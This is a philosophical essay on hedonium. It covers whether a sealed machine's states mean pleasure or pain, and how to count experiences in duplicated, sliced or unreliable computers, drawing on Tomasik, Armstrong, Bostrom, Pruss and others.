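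| Reward | Unsigned | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 3 | 3 |
| 0110 | 6 | 6 |
| 0111 | 7 | 7 |
| 1111 | 15 | −1 |
| 1011 | 11 | −5 |
| 1000 | 8 | −8 |

If the numbers are unsigned, the machine gave up the action just after its three largest rewards. If they are signed, it gave up after three punishments, which is a much simpler explanation. Tomasik compares this to teleological theories of content, which hold that what a signal represents depends on the function of the systems that produce or use it. We couldn't have worked out what the signal represents from its physical form. Some researchers think that bursts of dopamine mean "better than expected" and bursts of serotonin mean "worse than expected", and Tomasik points out that the two chemicals could just as easily have had the opposite roles.

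However, Tomasik's example assumes that the numbers are rewards. If they are unsigned costs, the machine continued after costs of 3, 6 and 7 and stopped after 15, 11 and 8, which makes equally good sense. Its experience then went from unpleasant to worse, rather than from pleasant to unpleasant as on the signed reading. We could test the two readings by offering the machine a choice between 0011 and 0111. It should prefer 0111 if the numbers are signed rewards and 0011 if they are costs.

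Choices of that kind show which experiences are better than others, but not where zero is, so we can't tell from them whether any of the experiences is good. Suppose we subtract 10 from every signed reward, so that all six are negative. A machine that always has to do something, and picks whatever it expects to be best, will choose exactly as before. If it could switch itself off, we might learn more from whether it did.

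### A loop that does nothing

A sealed block that repeats one blissful moment offers none of these clues. If it sends 0111 at every step to a program that learns nothing and has only one available action, we can read the signal as a reward of 7 or a cost of 7. We can also swap 0 and 1, which turns the signal into 1000, or −8 in two's complement. The block's behavior is consistent with all of these readings.

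A functionalist can reply that experience depends on structure, and that renaming the states leaves the structure unchanged. Ma and Kanai make this argument about labels in general. It is a good reply if pleasure and pain have different structures. Suppose a program continues what it is doing when a certain wire is high, and stops to search for an alternative when the wire is low. The program still continues in the high state whether we call that state "bliss" or "agony". If continuing is part of what makes a state pleasant, renaming the state doesn't change whether it is pleasant.

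The reply fails if pleasure and pain differ only in sign. A program might move a pointer around a ring of eight positions, one place clockwise when the wire is high and one place anticlockwise when it is low. If we swap high with low and clockwise with anticlockwise, we get the same rule, so we can't tell from the structure which state is pleasant. Similarly, *i* and −*i* are different numbers, but if we swap them throughout ordinary algebra, every true equation stays true.

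In an animal, approach and avoidance aren't interchangeable, because approaching food keeps the animal alive and approaching a predator doesn't. Inside a sealed block, "approach" and "avoid" may differ only in direction, like clockwise and counterclockwise movement around a ring. The builder therefore needs a theory of which structural difference separates pleasure from pain, and needs to build that difference into the block.

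Stripping the program down makes it harder to tell joy from misery. The program can carry on or search, but the blissful loop never uses the search. If the builder deletes the search to save energy, the remaining circuit carries on regardless, and a mind in hopeless pain with no escape to look for might do the same. On the view that unused branches matter, the deletion could remove what made the loop pleasant. On Klein's view, only working parts count, so the difference between pleasure and pain would have to lie in how those parts respond to one another during the loop.

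### Four Napoleons

Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI safety, thinks that a sealed loop lacks something more basic. Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, begins with a deliberately naive design: a program that sets a variable called "My_happiness" to its maximum and tells itself over and over that it has ultimate happiness. If English speakers exchanged the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same program would describe a universe of torment. A good functionalist would never have judged the program by its variable names, so this refutes only the naive design. But Armstrong thinks the problem extends to more elaborate ones, and he uses four cases to explain why:

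1. Napoleon directs his troops at Waterloo.
2. A robot takes his place, thinks in the same way and gives the same orders.
3. A virtual Napoleon directs virtual troops in a simulation of the battle.
4. A brain forms by pure chance out of the radiation from a black hole. It lasts for 24 hours, and by coincidence its mental processes exactly match Napoleon's.

Searle would separate the living Napoleon from the others. Armstrong instead separates the chance brain, because only its symbols correspond to nothing around it. The robot and the virtual Napoleon can predict what will happen if they send in the cavalry, then find out whether they were right. The chance brain's predictions are wrong or meaningless, and its surroundings will soon destroy it without it knowing why.

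He then asks what it would take for a happy program's symbols to have meaning. Suppose its joy builds on a happy memory. Calling a variable "memory" isn't enough, because we could rename it "spatula". The program has to store, retrieve and use information in such a way that an outside analyst would conclude that "spatula" could only mean memory. It also has to do this every time it runs, since a pointer to a separate memory module that never runs would be just another label.

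Expectation is even harder. Something that has expectations must be able to be surprised and change its mind, and its expectations should sometimes be right and sometimes wrong. In a loop that repeats identically, each expectation is either always right or always wrong. Armstrong concludes that a program that avoided these problems would need varied experiences and choices. He probably wouldn't object to filling the universe with such programs, but he thinks we should call them very happy agents, not hedonium.

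One commenter on the post objected that the chance brain reasons well from the data it has. To match Napoleon's thoughts for a whole day, it would have to start in the same state and receive the same sensory signals, and it would draw the same conclusions from them. Another commenter added that the brain's situation would seem the same from the inside. If so, Armstrong's distinction might matter to anyone who wanted to understand the brain's thoughts, but would make no difference to how the brain felt.

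A related objection was that Armstrong had answered a question about intelligence and meaning, but hedonium depends on the minimum requirements for feeling happy. These could be much lower, since an animal might be as happy as a person. Armstrong replied that he thought the minimum was *above* the human level, because it included a sufficiently complex environment as well as a mind. His examples don't establish that, because although memory and expectation seem to need the abilities he lists, it isn't obvious that a warm, pleasant sensation is about anything or could be mistaken.

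Someone else suggested filling the universe with people whose pleasure centres are constantly stimulated, or with brains without bodies. These would presumably feel real pleasure without doing much else, so why couldn't a computer? Armstrong asked whether such people would still be people if they never used their memories, and whether we could lobotomise them without changing anything. These questions cast doubt on whether they would be living human lives, but not on whether they would feel pleasure.

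The most useful objection for someone building hedonium concerned virtual reality. Armstrong allows that a virtual Napoleon's symbols have meaning. A commenter pointed out that a machine could run the virtual world inside itself, and its symbols would then count as meaningful even without outside contact. A sealed block of hedonium could do the same. The happy agent inside could look for virtual food and learn from its mistakes. Because eating would keep its virtual body going and starving wouldn't, approach and avoidance would no longer be mirror images. However, running the virtual world would take matter and energy, which Bostrom's AI had left out perception and memory to save.

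Armstrong later moved towards a less absolute view. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020), he imagines an encyclopaedia in Linear A, an ancient script that nobody can read. A short bilingual text would be enough to translate it, because the encyclopaedia's author knew about the world. A random text of the same length would need a translation key so long that the key itself contained all the information. On this view, whether symbols have meaning is a practical matter that depends on context, and he thinks the line between syntax and semantics is vague.

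This does little to settle whether a block is joyful or miserable. If joy and misery are mirror images in the block's program, a translation that makes the block joyful needs only one extra line, "swap good and bad", to make it miserable.

### Does meaning choose the program?

Armstrong worries that a program might run correctly and still mean nothing. On the semantic view of computation, which Shagrir defends in his book, meaning helps determine what a system computes. A system computes only if some of its physical states represent things, such as objects in its environment. P computes OR if its middle voltages represent the same thing as its high ones, but it computes AND if they represent the same thing as its low ones.

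On the semantic view, a sealed block whose states represented nothing would run no program. But Shagrir rejects the idea that the right program is enough for a mind, and the semantic view would make that idea circular for anyone who hoped to explain meaning in terms of programs. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf propose an alternative that appeals, where necessary, to functions that extend well beyond the device. A block that does nothing for anything outside itself would have trouble meeting that requirement too.

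Hemmo and Shenker argue that externalism of either kind is dualistic, because the physical surroundings can't single out one computation, and anyone who thinks they do must be adding some non-physical fact. They make a similar argument against the idea that physically different things can share a kind of experience. If brains and processors that feel joy have some physical feature in common, joy is that feature, and the identity theory is right. If they have nothing physical in common, we would need a list to know which things feel joy, and the list wouldn't be a physical fact.

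Despite the argument about lists, functionalists can still say that joyful brains and processors share a causal pattern, and that having this pattern is a physical fact about each of them. Hemmo and Shenker might reply that this is an identity theory under another name, but the view would still allow joy in a processor. It wouldn't solve the problem of regrouping, however, because P really has the causal patterns of both AND and OR.

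The charge against externalism also seems too strong. An externalist can say that a state represents whatever it evolved or learned to respond to, and evolution and learning are physical processes. Hemmo and Shenker would ask which features of those processes count, but we could ask the same about almost any classification, such as which things are tables. This question is a serious problem only when we need exactly one answer, as we do about whether a block is in agony.

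Externalism has a more worrying consequence for hedonium. Suppose we build two identical blocks, connect one to equipment that responds above 2.5 volts and the other to equipment that responds above 5 volts, and run them so that their voltages always match. If the surroundings determine the program and the program determines the feeling, one block could be in bliss while the other was in misery, and rewiring the equipment outside could turn one feeling into the other.

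## How many blissful experiences does one machine contain?

Suppose we connect both of those identical blocks to the same equipment, so that each runs the blissful program with matching voltages. Each block meets Chalmers's conditions for running the program, but those conditions don't determine whether there are two blissful experiences or one. Most hedonium plans assume the total view, so someone who wants to maximise bliss needs to know how many experiences to add up.

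### Two brains, one feeling?

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asked whether two brains in exactly the same physical state give rise to two experiences or only one. He called the view that there are two "Duplication" and the view that there is one "Unification". The views differ over the number of experiences, not the number of people, since one person might conceivably have two identical experiences at once.

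Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by working out what Unification would imply. If someone copied a brain in severe pain, the copy would add no pain, so a hedonist would have no reason to object. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere, whatever we do. If Unification were true, we could then never cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience we might cause would already exist.

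In such a universe, Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. Suppose the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. Nearly everyone who measures it will read 2.7, but a few people will read 3.1 because of some fault or delusion. We trust a reading of 2.7 because accurate readings are far more common. If each distinct experience exists only once, however many brains have it, then readings of 3.1 are just as common as readings of 2.7.

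Bostrom found only one philosopher who had explicitly accepted Unification: Arnold Zuboff, whose story about scattered neurons Maudlin discussed. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap them piece by piece until all the matter has changed places. If you began at one end, you seem to have ended up at the other without ever jumping there, so Zuboff concluded that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this puzzle is about where you are, and that there can still be two experiences on the table throughout, whichever one is yours.

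Unification would defeat the usual plan for hedonium, because a galaxy of identical blocks would contain exactly as much bliss as one block. Running a loop a second time would also add no bliss.

On Duplication, every block counts, but we still have to decide what one run is. If the toy machine passes through 300 states with its input held at 1, it completes the cycle A, B, C 100 times. But B, C, A is also a full cycle, and so is C, A, B. If we count every stretch of three consecutive states, we get 298 cycles. The extra 198 reuse states we have already counted, so a sensible rule would exclude them. We need a similar rule for machines that overlap in space.

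### Where one machine becomes two

Bostrom next asks at what point a second experience appears. He imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a mind together with a simulated world for it to live in. We then do the following to one of the wires:

1. We let signals pass along the wire as the program runs.
2. We imagine a flat plane running lengthwise through the middle of the wire. No current crosses it.
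3. We insert a thin sheet of insulation where we imagined the plane.
4. We cut through the sheet and move the two halves of the wire far apart.

Suppose we imagine a plane splitting every wire, memory register and logic gate in a computer lengthwise, put insulation along that plane, and then move the halves apart. The result is two computers running the same program. According to Duplication, the view that two identical runs produce two experiences, there was one experience at the start and there are two at the end. Imagining the plane can't have added the second experience, nor can moving the halves apart have done so, because they were already working independently. Bostrom concludes that the insulation doubled the experience.

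Before we inserted the sheet, no current crossed the plane, but some could have. If something had blocked the upper half of the wire, the current would have crossed into the lower half. The halves could not have carried out different computations, so they acted as one wire. Once the sheet is in place, each half responds only to its own inputs. Bostrom notes that Klein's account gives the same answer, because the halves don't have separate dispositions until the sheet divides them.

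The number of experiences therefore depends on whether a current could flow, even though none does, which will trouble anyone who shares Maudlin's doubt about counterfactuals. Tomasik reports on Reducing Suffering that many people don't think adding the insulation doubles the number of experiences, since the mind wouldn't notice the change. But if there were two minds afterwards, neither would notice the other, so we would expect no one to notice a change either way. Tomasik adds that consciousness, unlike energy, has no conservation law, and that our assessment can change when one unified system becomes two.

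### Fractions of an experience

We can also split the computer gradually. Suppose we divide every logic gate in two but let the halves rejoin before the next gate. A single gate is too simple to feel anything, and the halves never work separately for longer than one operation, so Bostrom thinks there is still only one experience. If we let longer and longer stretches of circuitry run separately, one of them will eventually be large enough to produce some experience by itself. Only that part of the experience then exists twice.

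Some machines guard against faults by doing everything three times and taking a majority vote. By Bostrom's test, such a machine has one experience if the vote happens after every gate, and three if it happens only at the end of each run.

The problem is harder if the insulation leaks. Bostrom imagines a device at every point along the sheet that lets a signal cross with probability *P*. When *P* is 1, the sheet makes no difference, and when *P* is 0, it separates the halves completely. Suppose that *P* is high and the devices reset themselves constantly, but by an enormous coincidence they all block every signal for the whole run, so the halves work separately.

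To decide whether luck is good enough, Bostrom turns to a single computer with unreliable parts. He describes three ways in which it might complete a program without a wrong step:

- Each part has a reliable core that a chance device sometimes disables, but on this run no device does so. The machine runs the program.
- Chance devices disable some of the cores, but the random outputs that replace theirs happen to be correct. The machine only mimics the program.
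- The parts have no reliable core. An AND gate, for example, simply has a 99% chance of giving the right output, and on this run every gate gets it right.

Suppose each gate in a machine works correctly 99% of the time, and we lower that figure little by little until each gate does no better than a coin toss. The machine would run the program with perfect gates but not with coin-tossing ones, yet it is implausible that the whole experience disappears at some exact percentage in between. We also can't say that only some parts of the experience survive, because all the gates are equally unreliable. Bostrom concludes that the *number* of experiences falls smoothly from one to zero, so a machine might contain 0.85 of an experience.

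The quantity of an experience is separate from its intensity, so a pain whose quantity falls from 1 unit to 0.3 hurts exactly as much as before. Bostrom says there is less pain in the same sense as when one person has a pain that two people used to have. He uses this idea against Chalmers, who argued that someone whose neurons were replaced with chips could hardly fail to notice their experiences fading. Bostrom replies that if only the quantity fell, the person would have nothing to notice.

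The argument makes a sharp cut-off look arbitrary, but it gives no way to calculate the fraction. A gate that is right 75% of the time is halfway between perfect and random, but the machine might contain half an experience or a millionth of one. Error-free runs also become very rare as they get longer. The toy circuit updates two wires at each step. If each update is right 99% of the time, the circuit has about an 89% chance of completing six steps without an error, but only about one chance in 540 million of completing a thousand.

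Bostrom allows that we could instead call the number indeterminate. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) distinguish intermediate numbers from indeterminate ones and defend the possibility of both. An intermediate number is exact but not whole, such as 0.3589 of a subject. An indeterminate number has no exact value, as when no fact determines whether a system is one subject or seventeen. They point out that most theories base consciousness on processes that can be partial or can overlap, so it would be surprising if subjects always came in whole numbers. Integrated information theory is an exception because it always gives a whole number, but a tiny change in a system's structure can then change the count enormously. Someone maximising a total can still add up intermediate numbers, but an indeterminate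 number makes the total indeterminate too.

### Slicing a water computer

In *The "Slicing Problem" for Computational Theories of Consciousness*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022) designed a computer that is especially easy to split. It uses water instead of electricity, with a stream standing for 1 and no stream for 0. In an AND gate, two pipes point at each other across a gap. If both are running, the jets collide and the water collects in a cup that leads to the output. If only one is running, its jet shoots past the cup and drains away. Swapping the drain and the output turns this into an XOR gate. These two gates can be combined to perform any logical operation, so a water computer could in principle run any program.

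The gates work the same way at every depth from front to back, so a thin, rigid sheet can slide in and divide every pipe and gate into a front half and a back half, each of which works as before. One press of a button inserts the sheet, and another removes it. While the sheet is in, food colouring in the front half never reaches the back. There are then two computers running the same program, with no more water than before.

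If each half has its own experience, as Duplication implies, pressing the button doubles the number of experiences. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this a consciousness-multiplying exploit, meaning a simple operation that adds identical conscious entities without adding significant mass. Removing the sheet would merge the two experiences back into one, which some people might regard as a kind of killing.

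We could avoid this by saying that identical computations share one experience, but then we have to say what happens when we alter one half slightly. There are three possible answers:

- Any difference, however small, creates a second experience. The exploit then returns, with a nudge in place of the sheet.
- A second experience appears once the differences pass some threshold. The exploit then occurs at the threshold.
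- The second experience emerges gradually. This avoids a sudden jump, but leaves a period in which the boundary between one experience and two is vague. That is hard to reconcile with the way our own experience seems unified and bounded.

Sharing also has an unpleasant moral consequence. If Alice, Bob and Carol were suffering in slightly different ways, nudging them into identical states would turn three sufferers into one. On some ways of adding up suffering, this would be worth doing even if it made whoever was suffering least feel worse.

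So a computational theory has to allow either consciousness-multiplying exploits or vague boundaries. Bostrom accepts both. He thinks that a perfect sheet doubles the experience and that a leaky one might add a fraction. The exploits also seem less damaging than Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest. Their objection relies on the intuition that the amount of experience should scale with the amount of matter, which computational functionalists already reject. Functionalists think that a small chip and a huge machine can have the same experience by running the same program, so they should not be surprised that half of a water computer can have the same experience as the whole.

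For anyone who still wants to avoid the dilemma, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that a theory of consciousness should have three features:

1. It should base how conscious a system is on something physical, such as the energy or charge in a field. Each half of a sliced system would then have less consciousness than the whole.
2. It should give a physical explanation of why experience is unified and where it ends. Fields are unified by default, and one complex enough to be conscious might have no spare dimension along which to slice it.
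3. It should explain why evolved organisms make use of consciousness. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy don't consider this strictly necessary, but think it would make a theory more credible.

The first feature is the main reason that slicing doesn't increase the amount of experience in this theory, but this result is built in as an assumption, because the theory ties experience to a quantity that slicing can't increase. We would need independent evidence that experience depends on that quantity. A builder who accepted the theory would also have to design a field rather than a program.

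### What an optimiser would do

If slicing doubled bliss, an optimiser would keep slicing until the gates were too thin to work. Twenty rounds would turn one water computer into 1,048,576, but if the original gates were a metre deep, each slice would be about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and the jets would have stopped working long before then. An optimiser who planned ahead would start with the thinnest gates that worked and insulate each machine from the others, leaving nothing to slice. Slicing therefore adds only a limited amount of bliss, which the optimiser could have had from the start by building thinner machines.

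Bostrom's test would still change the design. The AI in *Superintelligence* might save resources by letting many minds share most of their machinery. But if the minds are identical and share so much that they could never diverge, they count as one mind under this test, and most of the bliss is lost. The AI would do better to keep the copies separate and, if it needed a majority vote, to take it as late as possible. An optimiser that accepted Unification would have no use for copies, so it would make every block slightly different. If any difference were enough to make an experience distinct, 100 spare bits of memory would allow about 10^30 versions.

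In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, Pruss (2004) argues that a functionalist who counts two minds must also count a third. He imagines two identical blocks running in step and pairs each part of the left block with the matching part of the right. Each pair counts as a single part, which is "low" when both members are low, "high" when both are high, and broken if they ever disagree. The pairs follow the program just as the blocks do, so they make up a third mind. They also seem to pass Chalmers's test, because each pair occupies its own region, though a scattered one, and would go into the right next state.

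The same reasoning applies to every group of copies. With *n* copies there are 2^*n* − 1 groups, including groups of one. Ten copies would contain 1,023 minds, and 300 would contain more minds than there are atoms in the observable universe. An optimiser that accepted this count would prioritise keeping its copies synchronised over almost everything else.

Pruss rejects standard functionalism because he thinks it is absurd that copying one mind should produce three. One might reply that the pairs don't form a real system, since the blocks don't affect each other. Pruss then adds a guard who watches both blocks and will blow them up if they ever differ. This makes each block's fate depend on the other, but it is hard to believe that a guard who never intervenes brings a new mind into existence.

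A better reply is to count only the smallest systems that have a given kind of experience, a rule Tomasik (2015) considers in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*. A pair of blocks then counts as two minds, because each block can have the experience by itself. Pruss points out that one mind can contain another, for instance if a tiny conscious person replaced part of your brain and did its job. But that person's experiences would differ from yours, so the rule can count both of you.

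The rule still needs Bostrom's condition that strands of a wire count separately only if they could carry different signals. A thick copper wire contains many thin strands, each of which carries the signal. If every strand counted, an ordinary computer would contain a huge number of minds even without insulation between the strands.

### Weighing every reading

These counts assume that each machine, except Bostrom's unreliable ones, either runs the blissful program or doesn't. We could instead let every interpretation of every machine count to some degree. Paul Almond, an independent writer, proposed this in a series of essays and defended it in the comments on *Taking Occam Seriously* (steven0461, 2009), a LessWrong post that linked to them.

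Almond considers all the programs that could extract a mind from a description of a physical system. A mind's measure depends on the proportion of these programs that find it. If we write programs by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of writing a particular program of *K* bits is 2^−*K*, so every extra bit halves it. A mind therefore has a large measure if a short program can find it, but almost none if only a very long program can find it in a wall.

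Almond supports this with a thought experiment about a mind that encrypts itself in steps, each making it slightly harder to find. One commenter suggested that a reading is invalid once the program needed to find the mind is longer than the mind's own program. Almond replied that a mind of 10^21 bits would hardly stop existing because the program needed to find it had grown from 10^21 bits to 10^21 + 1. Since any other cut-off would be just as arbitrary, he thinks the mind's measure shrinks at each step.

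In another of Almond's examples, you know that you are one of two simulated people, one about to see a red ball and the other a blue one. If the simulations are equally easy to find, you should presumably give each colour a probability of one half. Almond thinks that as the blue simulation becomes harder to find, you should gradually come to expect red, although the person in it would feel no different. If the odds stayed even, a copy that exists only under some absurd reading of a wall would count as much as a copy in a working computer.

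If a 1,000-bit encryption key adds 1,000 bits to the shortest program for finding a mind, it divides the mind's measure by about 10^301. Turning every atom in the observable universe into an encrypted block of bliss would then achieve less than building one ordinary block. This is hard to accept if we think the encrypted machine really runs its program. *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness* (Leuenberger, 2021) also argues that functionally equivalent minds can differ greatly in how much experience they have, and that a realistic digital emulation would be orders of magnitude less conscious than a biological brain.

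Almond partly inspired the weighted sum over interpretations that Tomasik proposes on Reducing Suffering. To write it as a formula, let *p* be a physical system, *i* an interpretation of it, and *c*(*p*, *i*) the computation that *p* runs under that interpretation. If *V* is the moral value of a computation and *w* is the weight of an interpretation, then:

value of *p* = the sum of *V*(*c*(*p*, *i*)) × *w*(*p*, *i*) over all interpretations *i*

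The weights for each system add up to 1. If we consider only simplicity, Tomasik suggests making each weight *w* proportional to 2^−*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that turns a description of the physical system into a description of the computation.

Suppose a block has only two readings. On one, it runs a blissful program worth +1. On the other, which takes 10 more bits to describe, it runs a program of terrible suffering worth −1,000. Since 2^10 is 1,024, the blissful reading gets 1,024 times as much weight:

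| Reading | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss | +1 | 1,024/1,025 | +0.999 |
| Suffering | −1,000 | 1/1,025 | −0.976 |
| Total | | | +0.023 |

The blissful reading has 99.9% of the weight, yet the suffering cancels nearly all of its value. The block is just barely worth building.

### Testing the formula

The length of a description depends on the language we write it in. If another language made the suffering one bit easier to describe, relative to the bliss, the total would become negative:

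| Extra length of the suffering reading | Total |
|---|---|
| 9 bits | −0.95 |
| 10 bits | +0.02 |
| 11 bits | +0.51 |

Switching from one general-purpose language to another provably changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. That difference is negligible when we compare very long descriptions, but a translator can easily take up thousands of bits, and here a one-bit difference determines whether we should build the block or destroy it.

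Almond looked for a language with as little built-in bias as possible by testing pairs of languages against each other, without relying on any third language or particular hardware. A commenter replied that this would only exchange one bias for another. Even if Almond succeeded, we would still need a reason to think the amount of bliss in a machine depends on that language. Tomasik doesn't need such a reason, because he thinks we are free to choose the weights.

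The formula also gives enormous weight to very simple computations. Tomasik's example is a machine that goes from one state to another whatever its input is. Any physical process runs this program if we call everything before noon the first state and everything after noon the second. If the blissful program takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gets about 10^301 times less weight. Unless the two-state program has almost no value, it will dominate the total, and a builder should give the two-state programs running in every rock priority over minds.

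Tomasik considers accepting that simple computations matter most, since they occur everywhere in physics. The alternative is to give them so little weight that they don't matter even in total. Setting the weight at exactly zero for anything too simple to feel would bring back the kind of sharp line that the weights were meant to replace.

Very long interpretations also cause trouble, because an interpretation can do some of the computing itself. Adding 100 bits to an interpretation divides its weight by about 10^30, but 100 bits could be enough for an instruction to repeat a moment of misery 10^100 times. If these interpretations are allowed, their value can grow much faster than their weight shrinks. Almond even accepts that a program with no input can produce a real mind. In that case, some of the bliss and misery in the total would not depend on any matter, and converting a galaxy into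 hedonium would not change it.

Tomasik tried to correct the bias towards simple programs by also judging each reading on how well it predicts the machine's exact physical state. The two-state program does badly on this test, since we can infer very little about any voltage from knowing that it is after noon. But he noticed that the best reading would probably be the laws of physics, with every particle standing for itself. The blissful program would then rank lower because it leaves out too much detail.

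Finally, the formula's result depends on what we count as one system. If we apply the formula to each of two blissful blocks and add the results, the pair is worth about +2. If we treat the pair as a single system, then "the left block is blissful" and "the right block is blissful" are two interpretations of it. Their weights must add up to 1, so the pair is worth only about +1. We could add an interpretation in which both blocks are blissful and value it at +2, but we would already have to know that two runs are worth twice as much as one.

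Tomasik tried several rules for choosing which systems to count and found problems with all of them. Counting every possible collection of atoms in the observable universe gives about 2 to the power of 10^80 systems, including one made of half your brain and half the brain of someone on the other side of the planet. Requiring the atoms to be connected excludes that one, but we would still count your body, your body plus a cubic centimetre of air, and countless other variations as separate individuals. For now, he picks out whatever seems most unified at each level of organisation and adds up the results. By that method, a warehouse of hedonium would probably count as one mind per block, mainly because we notice the blocks when we look at it.
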